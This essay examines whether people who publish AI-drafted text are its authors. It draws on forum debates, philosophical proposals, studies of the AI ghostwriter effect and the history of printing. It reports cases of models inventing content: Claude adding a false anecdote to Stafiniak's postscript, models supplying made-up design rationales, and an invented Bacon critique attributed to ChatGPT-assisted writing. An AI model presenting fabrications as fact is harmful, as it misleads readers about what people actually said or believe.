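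When Buck disclosed Claude's role, he also linked to the draft he wrote before involving the model. The commenter later read that draft and found both statements in it word for word. The commenter then added a note saying that the statements were honest after all, and that it was hard to say whether Opus had "generated" the final post.

The two statements read the same before and after the commenter saw the draft, but learning where they came from was enough to change the commenter's verdict. This is good evidence for TsviBT's claim that text doesn't screen off thought. But it is also a counterexample to his title, if the title is meant to cover everything a model drafts, because this post contained real testimony that had passed through a model unchanged. Readers who never saw the draft had no way to know that.

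### Mixed texts and heavy revision

TsviBT would rather read the prompt than a model's draft. He argues that if the draft contains surprising claims you haven't investigated, you don't know enough to post it, and if you have investigated them, you can write something better yourself. If nothing in the draft is surprising, there is little reason to post it.

A commenter called the middle step false, because making text readable is a separate skill that not everyone has. James Miller, for example, who came to rely on AI for writing after his stroke, could investigate a claim thoroughly and still struggle to write it up. Others objected to the request for the prompt, because useful texts often come out of long conversations with many corrections, and running the same prompt again will normally produce something different. They are right that a prompt is a poor substitute for the finished text,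 but it may be more informative than the text to a reader who wants to know what the writer thought.

Another commenter thought the essay missed that AI help comes in degrees. TsviBT does allow for this in one sentence: "The more you change it, the less my objection applies, quantitatively."

He argues that thinking about a text can make it truer only if you would change the text on finding a fault. In the comments he accepted that his objection therefore weakens if someone checks a hundred points in a model's draft, ready to correct any of them, and finds them all correct, even though she has changed nothing. He expects this to be rare, since he thinks a careful reader of AI text will find plenty to change.

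On this account, the test is whether the words depend on the writer's judgment. The woman who keeps "nurses will quit" in her post after calling the hospital is in a different position from one who keeps it because it sounded good, even though their edits and final posts are identical.

A person can also testify about a text without claiming to have written it. One commenter imagines someone posting a model's summary of a document with a note saying that he has checked it closely and thinks the model did a great job. Because he keeps his own words separate from the model's, the note is plainly his testimony and gives readers a reason to rely on the summary.

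### Human writing also misstates its author

One commenter considered recent models more reliable than most people, and thought TsviBT should just have told readers not to cite dubious sources without checking them. Commenters on LessWrong's announcement also compared AI writing with human writing. One described the aim as ensuring that an author has all the thinking behind a text in mind and will never reread it and find that it isn't what he meant. Another replied that purely human writing doesn't meet this standard either. A third agreed but thought AI writing was much worse.

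Nobody in that exchange offered figures, but there is a reason to expect a difference. When people write badly, their mistakes usually relate to what they were trying to express. TsviBT values text that is literally wrong if it comes from someone struggling to put an interesting idea into words, because a reader may work out what the person meant. If the woman writes clumsily that the bus "is the hospital," a reader can guess that she means the night staff depend on it. If a model has smoothly replaced her point with a more common one, the reader has nothing from which to work out what she meant.

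People can also write fluently without giving testimony. One reader realized that the essay explained a long-standing annoyance with people who play devil's advocate. Their arguments are often shallow, much like a model's output, because nobody involved can say what makes the position convincing.

Another commenter argued that if readers should care about the process behind words, then ad hominem attacks are good reasoning. This would be a serious problem if TsviBT's point applied to arguments whose premises readers can check for themselves, because attacking the person who makes such an argument is a fallacy. But the 50-minute wait at the bus stop is testimony, and it is reasonable to ask whether the person giving it was there, as a court does with a witness.

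### Opinions and the word "I"

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, has a rule that he writes any text on his blog that expresses opinions or uses "I". He lets models proofread his posts. He also lets them update software documentation and write a project's introductory file, but he removes anything that sounds like an opinion.

His example is the sentence "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain." It gives a reason for a design decision, but the model wasn't there when he made the decision, so it "just made up" the reason. The sentence looks like a neutral description and has no "I" in it, so a search for first-person pronouns would miss it. In the night-bus post, "residents are increasingly worried" would be a similar case.

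The computer company Oxide advises employees never to use a model to write chat messages, emails or review comments, where the reader clearly expects a person's own words. Its guidance is more relaxed about what it calls operational writing, such as documentation of part of a system, where the reader expects "correctness, not authorship." An employee still has to verify that text and take responsibility for it. This distinction is roughly the one between the Collatz number and the veterans' stories.

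Oxide also objects to AI prose for a reason unrelated to opinions. Writing normally takes more effort than reading, so a reader who gets stuck on a difficult passage can assume that the writer understood it and that it is worth another try. An AI-written passage may be confusing because there is nothing in it to understand. Jeff Kaufman, an EA Forum user, similarly hates writing a careful reply to a post's arguments and then learning that the author wasn't really trying to make them.

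### Nick Laing's wish for human contact

Nick Laing wants people to write their own posts for a different reason: to preserve their distinctive voice. In his February 2026 EA Forum poll, *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?*, he told users to consider only who wrote the words, and to set aside who came up with the ideas and how good the post was. His own limit was around 30%, the point where he feels a person's voice begins to fade.

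"I want to talk with you," he wrote. "I want to hear your voice." He worries about a forum where one person's bot writes a post, another person's bot replies, and the people perhaps read it later. He values content and human connection about equally on the forum, because its members are trying to work together and need some comradeship.

This objection doesn't depend on anyone being misled. If the woman checks every sentence of her AI-drafted post, agrees with all of it and can answer any question about it, the complaint about unreliable testimony no longer applies, but Laing would still feel that he hadn't quite heard from her. Better models won't necessarily change this, since he said that even when they write better than people, he might want to keep some spaces where humans talk only with humans.

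Others didn't share the preference, or didn't apply it to forum posts. OscarD would mind if a friend used AI for a poem or a birthday card, but he reads the forum mainly for its content. When Laing pressed him, he agreed that its communal side matters too. Michael St Jules, who evaluates grant applications, was willing to let people post entirely AI-written text and see what happened to the forum. But he prefers applicants to write their own applications, since a grant is a bet on the person's abilities as well as the project. His reason is closer to TsviBT's than to Laing's, because he reads the application partly as evidence about the applicant's mind.

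Both concerns came up in one exchange under the poll. Evander H. wrote that AI was "just an efficiency tool" and that words were a delivery mechanism for ideas. He said he had drafted the comment by voice and with Claude. Laing replied that he was a little sad because the message had broken a connection they would otherwise have had, and asked whether Evander really believed all of it or whether the AI had slightly warped his view. Evander wrote the next comment himself. He still saw AI mainly as an efficiency tool, but he agreed that there were tradeoffs and admitted, "I was wrong and influenced by Claude!" He lowered the share of a post he would let AI write from about 80% to perhaps 70%.

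## Views in between: curator, co-author, or no author at all

Defenders of tool use call the woman with the night-bus post its author, while TsviBT holds that a model's words can't substitute for hers. Several writers reject both views and might call her the post's curator, its senior author with a machine as junior author, or one contributor among thousands. Some philosophers think a text like hers may have no author. Nearly all of them agree that a person must still be accountable for the text, so they mainly disagree about who composed it and who deserves credit.

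### The signer as curator

Stafiniak draws on years of reading in philosophy, develops his ideas over several hours of conversation with Claude, and publishes the result under Claude's name. Claude supplies some of the supporting arguments, examples and citations. He keeps them because they "paint a picture interesting enough to be worth presenting", and he acknowledges that the articles don't faithfully transcribe his considered views. He concedes more than the usual defender of AI drafting, who says the ideas are the writer's and the model only words them.

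He does think steering is a real contribution. He compares it to writing poetry, which he did seriously for many years, because a poet also tries out words to reach something he hasn't yet verbalized. After the model surveys a subject, he senses what is missing and writes a brief prompt, sometimes only a phrase, to direct the model to it. He admits that for most of his articles he just reads some philosophy, tells Claude what to write about, and edits the text.

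Publishers already use this role. Colella's *The language of the digital air* discusses AI-written books such as *I Am Code*, whose listed author is the model code-davinci-002. The people behind these books appear as prompters, editors or curators, and long accompanying notes give clues about how they worked with the program.

A museum curator doesn't imply that she agrees with the paintings, but readers of an argument usually want to know what its publisher believes. Stafiniak accepts that mixed prose gives them less evidence of his beliefs, and he proposes marking which claims he would defend under pressure and which he is only trying out. He also calls his articles conjectures, and says it would matter more whose views they were if he were presenting settled positions. Curation therefore suits his philosophy blog better than it suits the night-bus post, which is meant to persuade a council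 to act.

Selecting for interest also protects only weakly against the failure that worries him most. He thinks current models can build a coherent picture, with arguments and citations, that drifts toward what the user would like to be true. Such a picture is likely to look interesting.

Stafiniak's own essay contains a small invented detail. Its postscript says that a friend challenged him and Claude after reading a draft. Stafiniak added a bracketed note saying that Claude had jumped to conclusions and the friend had never seen the article. An author would normally delete a false sentence, but he left it in and corrected it beside the text, as a curator might. He could catch this error because it was about his own life, but an invented nuance in another philosopher's position would be harder to spot.

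### A senior author with a machine for a junior

Hurshman and colleagues argue from two imaginary professors. Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. Charlie writes the draft, Smith criticizes it, and Charlie revises. Smith then checks the argument and the references and signs as senior author. Jones does exactly the same with a language model that is also called Charlie, and discloses it. The argument has two premises:

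1. Smith counts as an author of her paper.
2. Jones has as good a claim to authorship as Smith does.

Jones is therefore an author, even if she typed none of the manuscript. The medical editors' criteria support the first premise, because they accept critical review in place of drafting. The second depends on the two women having contributed the same things. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises, and without the first, many senior researchers would no longer count as authors.

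Hurshman and colleagues say that Jones does not coauthor her paper, and they stay neutral on whether the model is a junior author, so Klenk isn't quite right to class their proposal as co-authorship between human and model. In slides for a talk on the same argument, Earp, one of the four, answers the junior-author question with "No, not right now".

The argument is also narrower than it may seem. Users who don't critically review the text fail the criteria, which rules out method E. "Author" is also a technical term in research, where a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccine modeling had more than 15,000 authors. Hurshman and colleagues accept that using a model may conflict with authorship more fundamentally in fiction and poetry, where finding the words is much of the work. Although forum posts aren't poetry, their readers often care more about the wording than readers of a vaccine study do.

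A contributor to a BMJ blog objects that a scholar who submits AI-generated text as its author makes a false or very misleading claim, because the scholar didn't do the research, and disclosing the source doesn't change that. The objection is strong against someone who asks for a finished paper and submits it, but weaker against Jones, who supplied the thesis and checked the result.

The more serious difference between the professors is that the human Charlie can take responsibility for his share of the work and the model can't. Hurshman and colleagues reply that Jones must then vouch for every part herself, including parts that Smith could leave to her postdoc. Doing so may even make her contribution more authorial than Smith's. This reply works as long as Jones can check everything. If the model runs a statistical analysis that she doesn't understand, nobody can take responsibility for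 it.

### Listing the model as a co-author

Some people would put the model in the byline. Cal Poly's *AI-Assisted Authorship* (2023) criticized the journal *Nature* for forbidding this and proposed two considerations instead. One is continuity, or how much of the model's contribution survives in the final product. The other is creditworthiness, or whether a human would normally get credit for that kind of contribution. The model's contribution to the night-bus post made by method D would do well on both, since most of its sentences survive and a human who had written them would expect some credit.

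Hurshman and colleagues also see a practical reason. Jones is listed as the sole author of her paper and Smith only as the last author of hers, although they did the same work. *Return of the solo author* (2026) describes this problem across science. A single name on a paper used to mean that one researcher had done the work alone. If a model did much of it, neither the author list nor the record of past collaborations shows this. The study found a return to solo authorship that was, if anything, strongest among researchers least used to publishing alone. It also warns that junior researchers may lose the training in writing and analysis they get from working with senior ones.

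Most editors still refuse to list AI as an author. In Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, the editor of the journal *Ethics* says that every author must be able to take moral and legal responsibility for a submission. An AI tool can't take either, and it can't sign a copyright agreement. This makes hidden AI drafting awkward for journals to correct. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) treats it as a form of ghost authorship. When editors discover a human ghost author, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) suggests adding the missing name to the author list, but the article says that AI should not get a byline.

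Levy thinks the appeal to responsibility proves too much, because many human coauthors can't answer for their papers either. He gives journals three options:

- They can stop requiring accountability. Models might then qualify as authors already.
- They can enforce it strictly, which would exclude models and a great many people. Those people might get a lesser status that he calls "authorship-lite".
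- They can require each author to answer only for his or her own contribution. Most current human authors would keep their status and models would still be excluded.

Levy considers the last option the least disruptive, but it still needs an addition for AI drafting, because somebody has to answer for what the model contributed. If that person is the woman who publishes the post, she is again in Jones's position and has to vouch for everything.

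Consent is another, less important obstacle. Sentient Syllabus' *Silicone Coauthors* reports that ChatGPT refused when asked whether it would agree to co-author a work. The paper attributes the refusal to a built-in filter and argues that anyone who willingly contributes has implicitly consented. That may be true of a person who could have declined, but it hardly applies to a program that drafts nearly anything on request.

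### Texts with no author

Irmak (2024), in *Artifacts Without Authors*, argues that generative AI has produced artifacts that have no author. This challenges the common view of artifacts as intentional products of human activity, which suggests that every artifact has an author. Klenk groups Irmak's paper with a 2024 article by Nawar on "authorship gaps", which also describes AI outputs as authorless works. Klenk notices that other philosophers deny that a model can be an author but then give it another role that normally belongs to people, such as co-author. The authorless view avoids that tension.

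Irmak argues that *some* artifacts have no author, not that every AI-drafted text lacks one. Among the five night-bus posts, E is the best candidate for an authorless text, since the woman typed one line and pasted in the reply. She chose none of the words and supplied hardly any of the argument, and if the model has no intentions, it can't be the author either. D is much harder to call authorless, because she wrote the ten points and edited the draft.

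If a text has no author, it is unclear what settles its meaning. *Texts Without Authors* examines six theories of how literary works get their meaning and singles out two for AI texts. One is conventionalism, which holds that the conventions of language fix what the words mean. On the other, readers imagine an author who could have written the text and ask what that author would have meant. Suppose the post says "the last bus leaves before the hospital shift ends", and a reader can't tell whether this refers to the evening service or the night bus. If the woman used method A, the reader can ask her what she meant, but if she used method E, she can only interpret the sentence, as the reader does.

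The woman in E still published her post. An abstract on Foucault News (2026) calls "AI authorship" a category mistake because statistical systems can't be accountable or justify themselves in dialogue. It redefines authorship as stewardship of a mixed writing process and says that identifiable people must remain answerable for the output. On that account, she is a careless steward of the post, whether or not anybody composed it.

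### Credit spread over many contributors

In *Diffusing the creator*, Khosrowi and colleagues propose that credit should go to a collective. As Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) summarize it in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, the framework rates each contribution on five dimensions: relevance and control (including whether it was redundant), originality, time and effort, leadership and independence, and directness.

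In the night-bus post, a friend who thought up the ten points would rate highly on originality, and the woman who decided to write the post and rejected three drafts would rate highly on leadership. The model's contribution is the most direct, because its sentences are on the page. The people whose writing trained the model also contributed, although almost any one of them was redundant. These ratings describe what happened better than a single byline does, but two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about how to weigh effort against originality.

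The other difficulty is finding out who contributed. According to *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (2026), a human creator can credit her influences fairly easily, but generative AI obscures the link between old work and new, so its user can't. The paper takes up a formal standard that Livni and colleagues proposed in 2024. An algorithm $M$ receives a set of source works $S$ and returns both an output $y$ and a credit set $C$:

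$$M(S) = (y, C), \qquad C \subseteq S.$$

The standard requires $C$ to include every source on which $y$ significantly depends. A post that closely follows one article about hospital buses would have to credit that article. But the claim that nurses will quit may draw on hundreds of similar articles, and removing any one of them would probably not change it. The standard would then require no credit for any of them, even though the claim depends on them as a group.

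Credit may also be worth less than it used to be. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that nobody can claim credit for a use that can't be observed. It also quotes Hardinges and Bejan's warning that creators can receive attribution "and still lose the traffic that funded their work".

### Who gets the credit and the blame

These arguments concern who deserves credit, but researchers have also measured how people assign it. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argued on philosophical grounds that users can still be blamed for bad AI output but deserve less praise for good output. Klenk infers that people who rely more on these programs will risk more blame and earn less praise.

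The later experiment with Robin's blog post largely supported the prediction. It doesn't show that people blame AI users more than they praise them, because it compared each judgment with the same judgment about a post Robin wrote manually.

It also leaves open whether AI was the reason, since Robin might have lost as much credit by hiring a human writer. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?* (2025), Formosa, Bankins and colleagues asked 602 people about a human author who had received a low, medium or high degree of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. The degree of help affected how much authorship, creatorship and responsibility participants assigned to the author, but it didn't matter who or what had helped. On this evidence, the woman loses credit because she had so much help, and would lose about as much if her cousin had written the post.

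The responsibility result is less consistent with the asymmetry, since responsibility varied with help in Formosa's study, while blame for Robin's harmful post changed little outside the United Kingdom. But the questions were quite different. A novelist who had a lot of help may seem less responsible for the novel, but Robin had published disinformation after quickly skimming it.

The words people use for the program can also shift credit. Cao cites research by Epstein and colleagues (2020) on AI art, in which describing the AI as an autonomous agent moved some credit and responsibility from the artist to the technology's developer, even when the artist had made the final selection. Crediting a post to "Claude" tells readers how the text came about, but it might therefore also change how they judge the person who published it.

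### The AI ghostwriter effect

People are also inconsistent about their own AI-written texts. For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 with GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. In the first, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose one of three AI drafts for a third, and were given an AI text for the fourth. They then uploaded all four to a blog-style website with an empty field for the author's name.

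The researchers asked participants who each text should belong to, on a scale from −50 (me) to +50 (the AI). Participants felt much less ownership of all three kinds of AI postcard than of the one they wrote themselves. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author field, and most put only their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. One participant explained that people would be "offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered".

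In the second experiment, 96 new participants each received two postcards. The researchers said that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter named Sasha had written the other, though GPT-3 had produced both. This time people chose the author from a menu that included the AI, Sasha and themselves. The share who named the AI was far higher:

| Experiment | Supposed writer | Author field | Named the writer |
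|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022, postcard received unedited | AI | empty text box | 7 of 30 |
| December 2022 | AI | menu | 71 of 96 |
| December 2022 | Sasha | menu | 79 of 96 |

The menu probably explains much of the increase, since it showed people that naming an AI was possible. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, so they don't isolate the menu's effect. Still, the result suggests that many people in the first experiment weren't determined to hide the AI.

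Draxler and colleagues also conclude that people credit human ghostwriters more readily than AI ones. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper makes it look. Let $b$ be the number of participants who named only Sasha and $c$ the number who named only the AI. The test the researchers used, McNemar's, computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

The table gives $b - c = 8$. Since 25 people didn't name the AI and 17 didn't name Sasha, $b + c$ must lie between 8 and 42, which puts $\chi^2$ between about 1.5 and 8. The paper reports 31.92, which these counts can't produce. The possible range includes 3.84, the cutoff for significance at the usual 5% level, so we can't tell from these counts whether the difference of eight people is due to chance.

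Both experiments took place before *Nature* and other publishers had policies on crediting AI, and the postcards had no real recipients. The experiments are good evidence that people could sign a text they didn't feel was theirs, but poor evidence of how often people do so now.

### Getting the feeling of ownership back

More recently, researchers have looked for ways to make AI-assisted text feel like the writer's own. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), Zhang, Bu and Dhillon had 176 people write a business email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a persona that presented the model as a writing coach. The model, GPT-4o, suggested one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked.

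The researchers measured psychological ownership by averaging four ratings on a 7-point scale, covering ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection to the text. Ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. This is a large drop given that AI text made up only about 30% of the final drafts. Writers also reported about 0.9 points less mental effort on a similar scale.

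However, each kind of help came with a different writing task. Some people may feel less attached to a proposal for an invented product than to an email, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the AI. For the same reason, the slightly smaller drop with Emma doesn't show that the persona helped. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that the persona didn't prevent the loss.

Matching the writer's style worked better. A random half of the participants supplied a writing sample, and the model adapted its suggestions to that style. These participants' sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher than the other half's, so matching recovered a little under half of the loss.

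Draxler and colleagues had found no such benefit, possibly because their study was designed differently. They collected writing samples from all participants and told them all that the model was personalized, but trained it on samples from only half of them. In the newer study, only the people who got matched suggestions had supplied a sample. Those participants may have felt more ownership because the sentences sounded like them, or partly because they had contributed their own writing to the system. But Draxler's experiment had only 30 participants and used an older model, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

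Effort does seem to help in other settings. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people write longer prompts partly restored their sense of ownership. In the postcard experiment, people who felt more in control of a text also tended to feel more ownership of it.

People can feel more ownership of a text without having composed more of it. With style matching, people felt more ownership even though the AI's share of their drafts rose by about five percentage points. If a model imitated the woman's style well enough, the sentence about nurses might feel like her own, even if she had never considered the claim before reading it. *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that earlier studies also found differences between the authorship people claimed and what they had measurably contributed, but that few examined both systematically.

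## The printing-press analogy

Defenders of AI drafting often compare it to the printing press, which also had critics but which nobody now thinks makes a writer less of an author. In *Every Generation Calls It Cheating*, the photographer and writer Abbott lists the press first among the tools that people called cheating, followed by photography and Photoshop, and says of the objectors, "They have been wrong for centuries." Rye defends his own method the same way in *Writing Has Never Been About the Hand That Holds the Pen*. He drafts chapter synopses for his fantasy novels by hand and has a model turn them into prose, and he thinks people who deny that he is a real writer are "making the same argument 15th-century scribes made about the printing press." Ingram also groups AI with the press, though he grants that AI is somewhat different because companies train models on data they have no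 rights to.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Critics condemned the printing press as an illegitimate way to produce texts.
2. Those critics were wrong.
3. AI drafting is like printing in the respects that matter.
4. So people who condemn AI drafting as illegitimate are also wrong.

The printing-press analogy bears on authorship only if the press's early critics were also talking about authorship. If they objected to the press because it cost them money, their mistake has little to do with whether the woman who signs the night-bus post is its author.

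### The Genoese scribes' petition

Rye relates that scribes in Genoa petitioned in 1474 to outlaw the press because it employed "uneducated people." Giuliani, in *Notizie sulla tipografia ligure sino a tutto il secolo XVI*, published the Latin text of a petition by the scribes from the Genoese government archive, along with the officials' reply of 11 May 1472. The 1474 date comes from a scholar named Laire, who reported a similar document in a noble family's papers. Giuliani thought that Laire had misread the year or that the scribes had tried again two years later.

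The scribes wrote that foreigners had recently come to the city and were destroying their trade, which also supported many poor citizens who copied books in secret. They said the printers carried none of the city's public burdens and would leave once they had made some money, as they had done elsewhere. They also said that if printing took hold, nobody would learn to "write well" (*bene scribere*) any more, meaning penmanship. They did not complain about uneducated workers.

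The copyists' guild asked the city to reserve a short list of books for its members, mainly prayer books and Latin schoolbooks, but not to outlaw the press. It described these books as few and of little value among the countless books that printers could make. It wanted harsh enforcement, including the power to seize forbidden copies and have the printers arrested. It also asked the city to ban handwritten books that some scribes and priests were selling on a kind of animal skin that held the letters for barely two years.

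Nobody knows what the city decided. Staglieno, in *Sui primordi dell'arte della stampa in Genova*, describes the petition as a proposed compromise between two trades and rejects the tale that Genoa banished its first printers. He found contracts in which three prominent lawyers agreed in February 1471 to finance two printers with at least 50 gold ducats, in return for seven of every hundred books. Staglieno blames the slow start of printing in Genoa on quarrels among business partners, not on the scribes. At least one local bookseller, Bartolomeo Lupoto, adapted. He had dealt only in manuscripts, including the kinds of books on the scribes' list, and went on to sell printed books with added decoration, according to History of Information's *Scribes in Genoa Attempt to Block Competition from Printers*.

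### What other early critics said

The harshest attack on printing came from Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano. In 1473 or 1474 he wrote to the doge, the chief magistrate of Venice, and begged him to suppress the presses. In the English translation in History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing*, he complains that printers have driven scribes from their homes, that they sell books so cheaply that anyone can buy them, and that young girls are reading Ovid. He calls writing "a maiden with a pen, a harlot in print." He was also promoting a handwritten book of his own, a volume about the saints that he sent with the letter in the hope of a reward.

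In the translation, Filippo laments that "a true writer dies of hunger." History of Information explains that "writer" here means a scribe, though a modern reader will probably picture a starving author. *Benedictine monks versus Gutenberg* (Hicks, 2025) quotes the phrase without that explanation and presents one monk's letter as a petition from the Benedictines. Rye attributes the insult calling the press a whore to a different monk, Johannes Trithemius.

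Trithemius, the abbot of Sponheim in Germany, wrote a book in praise of copying by hand. Benecchi (2024), in *Édition, traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème*, explains that another abbot requested it in 1492 to persuade his monks to keep copying. In a passage quoted by History of Information, Trithemius argued that words on parchment would last a thousand years, but a paper book two hundred at most. In a passage translated on the blog Purple Motes, he added that printers often neglected spelling and ornament. He also told the monks that copying was a "sacred labor" requiring more diligence than printing, and that anyone who used the press as an excuse to stop was hiding his sloth.

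He supported printing, though. He had the book itself printed in Mainz in 1494, according to the ISTC catalogue record *De laude scriptorum*. Under him the monastery's library grew from 48 books to about 2,000, many of them printed. Brann (1979), in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, counts him among the most vigorous advocates of printing in the Renaissance. His religious argument is that copying benefits the monk who does it. Someone could similarly argue today that drafting by hand benefits a writer. That would be a reason to practice writing, but it wouldn't imply that anyone who skips the practice has no claim to the text.

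Scholars had a different complaint, that printers were circulating bad texts. The historian Alexander Lee, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*, cites Niccolò Perotti, who argued in 1470 that the books then on sale contained so many mistakes that they should never have been printed. Perotti had at first considered printing an enormous benefit, according to History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship*. He changed his mind over the editing of Giovanni Andrea Bussi, a bishop who prepared classical texts for the press in Rome, and called for someone to oversee everything printed there. Another scholar, Gerolamo Squarzafico, deplored the illiteracy of printers in a letter he wrote as if from Francesco Filelfo, who had recently died.

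### Fust, the Church and Francis Bacon

Several other popular stories are less reliable than the one about Genoa. Rye repeats the story that scribes in Paris accused Johann Fust, Gutenberg's financier, of witchcraft because they thought no human hand could have made such uniform Bibles. No contemporary document supports this, according to *Johann Fust*, an entry in the French national library's catalogue. The tale of Fust getting into trouble in Paris dates only from the later sixteenth century, long after his death in 1466. In that version his offense was overcharging, and later writers changed it to sorcery.

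Ingram remarks in passing that the Church tried for as long as it could to spread the idea that printing presses were an abomination. Eisenstein's *Divine Art, Infernal Machine*, a history of how Western readers received printing, finds that churchmen mostly welcomed it. They liked that it could standardize prayer books, which had varied from place to place, and Bussi called printing a "holy art" in 1468. Trettien, in *Eisenstein 2011*, a set of reading notes on the book, quotes Eisenstein's conclusion that the stories of hostile monks, witchcraft charges and ruined scribes "seem to be baseless." That may go slightly too far, since Filippo was certainly a hostile monk and the Genoese scribes did fear ruin. But she also writes that positive responses in Europe far outweighed negative ones, which makes premise 1 weaker than Abbott and Rye suppose.

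A more recent story had no basis. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen published a blog post that named Francis Bacon as the most important seventeenth-century critic of the printing press and listed four objections Bacon had supposedly raised. Bacon did write about the press, but as one of three inventions that had changed the world. *ChatGPT on printing, arithmetic, the clockwork universe, and the steam engine* (2023), a post on the blog New Savanna, concluded that Cowen had made up the critique, "no doubt" with ChatGPT's help, and had been waiting for his readers to notice.

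Cowen's commenters noticed the problem with the claim about Bacon, but the New Savanna blogger admits that he missed it at first because he knew little about Bacon. Readers had good reason to expect a well-known scholar to have some grounds for a signed claim, and most couldn't have judged it from the text alone. People who rely on the analogy should probably look up their early critics of printing before quoting them.

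### Scribes and authors were different people

None of the critics described above claimed that a writer stopped being the author of a work when it was printed. An exchange on LessWrong helps explain why. A post about AI and creative work had said that handwriting was an author's most valuable skill in 1400, so authors facing the press were probably terrified. A commenter objected that scribe and author were largely separate occupations, and challenged the poster to name three well-known fifteenth-century authors who had made their living as scribes. The commenter pointed out that Chaucer did not finish an installment of the *Canterbury Tales* and then write out a hundred copies for sale.

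The post's author accepted the correction and revised his argument. He now argued that copying made up most of a book's value, so authors would have feared that each book would soon be worth very little. The commenter replied that this still made no sense, because scribes paid authors nothing for each copy. Authors had no more reason to worry about cheap copying than about a new writing material that put sheep farmers out of business.

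The post's author then made a more tentative argument, that any big change in how books are made might frighten writers, and that a few authors could supply the whole market if readers didn't buy more books as prices fell. This is possible, but it is a guess about how authors felt, and the surviving testimony suggests the opposite. Lee quotes the Florentine scholar Bartolomeo della Fonte, who thought printers could "confer eternity" on a text and expected print to bring modern authors certain fame. Eisenstein does find early modern writers who were at first grateful to their printers and later disgusted with them, but they were complaining about the printers as business partners.

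Filippo is a partial exception to the commenter's rule, since he translated texts and wrote a few works of his own as well as copying. But the income he feared losing came from copying.

The exchange seriously weakens premise 1. Some people did condemn the press, but for threatening a trade, spreading errors or corrupting the young. Rye's critics say that he didn't write his novel. A fifteenth-century scribe could not have made that argument against a printed book, because everybody knew the printer hadn't written it.

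The comparison works better when it is about jobs, because it then doesn't depend on what an author is. Language Log's *Scribal job security* (2026) links a comic strip to the debate about AI and employment, and adds that printing was a step forward from copying by monks. The history also gives some idea of what might follow. Lee reports that patrons were still commissioning manuscripts decades after the first presses opened, and that the Cretan scribe Zacharias Callierges gave up copying to become a printer, then went back to it when his press failed.

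### Whether the critics were wrong

Abbott's claim that past critics were always wrong is too simple even for printing. Trithemius seems to have been wrong about paper, since libraries still hold copies of the 1494 edition of his own book. Filippo was wrong to want the presses shut down. But Lee thinks the scholars' complaints about errors were largely justified. Shortly before Filippo wrote his letter, a printer in Bologna issued a very inaccurate edition of Ovid. Readers prized it because it was the first printed edition, and neglected a far better one published in Rome a few months later. Filippo also correctly predicted that ordinary people with cheap Bibles would start interpreting scripture for themselves.

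There is a further problem with reasoning from a list of tools whose critics lost. Abbott chose the press, photography and Photoshop because people eventually accepted them, and once people accept a tool they nearly always think its critics were wrong. Let $W$ mean that the critics of a new tool were wrong, and $A$ that people later accepted the tool. Abbott's examples suggest that $P(W \mid A)$ is high. For a tool that people are still arguing about, we need

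$$P(W) = P(W \mid A)\,P(A) + P(W \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that people eventually accept half of the tools that critics condemn. If the critics were wrong about 95% of the accepted tools and 10% of the rest, then $P(W)$ is about 0.53. The real numbers could be higher or lower, but a list of successes contains no information about the failures. Essay mills, for example, also help people with writing by selling finished assignments to students. Universities called them cheating and still do, and defenders of AI drafting leave them off the list.

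Abbott also predicts that AI assistance will become as ordinary as spell-check. That may well be right, but wide use wouldn't answer TsviBT's objection to AI drafting, which is that readers can't tell from a model's sentences what the person who posted them believes. The objection never applied to the press. If the woman wrote her 800 words herself and had them printed as a leaflet, every copy would still state what she thinks about the night bus.

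The list has some value as a warning against rejecting AI drafting only because it is new or involves a machine, since that standard would also have ruled out printing. A critic with a more specific reason can accept everything in Abbott's history without giving up the objection.

### Copying words and supplying them

Premise 3 has the most serious problem. A printer makes copies of a text that someone has already written, while a language model takes a prompt and adds words that the person hasn't chosen. Webster makes this objection in *An Illusion Pristine* to people who use Gutenberg to promote language models. He argues that printing took work away from scribes, but every printed text still began with "someone, somewhere, putting thoughts to paper."

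*Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment*, a post on the blog New Savanna, criticizes Cowen, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the biographer Walter Isaacson for treating the press as a source of new ideas when it only spread them. The blogger gives a bigger role to calculation with Arabic numerals, which entered Europe early in the thirteenth century. Anyone who followed the steps got the same answer, and this helped people to imagine nature as a mechanism with its own rules. He is writing about history, but his distinction between spreading a thought and helping to produce one also applies to authorship.

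The two machines compare as follows.

| Feature | Printing press | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the person supplies | A finished text | Anything from one line to a full draft |
| What the machine produces | Many copies of the same words | A new text |
| Source of the wording | Whoever wrote the manuscript | The model, except where it keeps the person's own words |
| When the person first knows the wording | Before the press runs | After the model has produced it |
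| How to find a mistake in transmission | Compare the copy with the manuscript | Compare it with the draft, if there was one |
| Whose work the machine takes over | The scribe's | The composer's |
| What becomes cheaper | Copies | Drafts |

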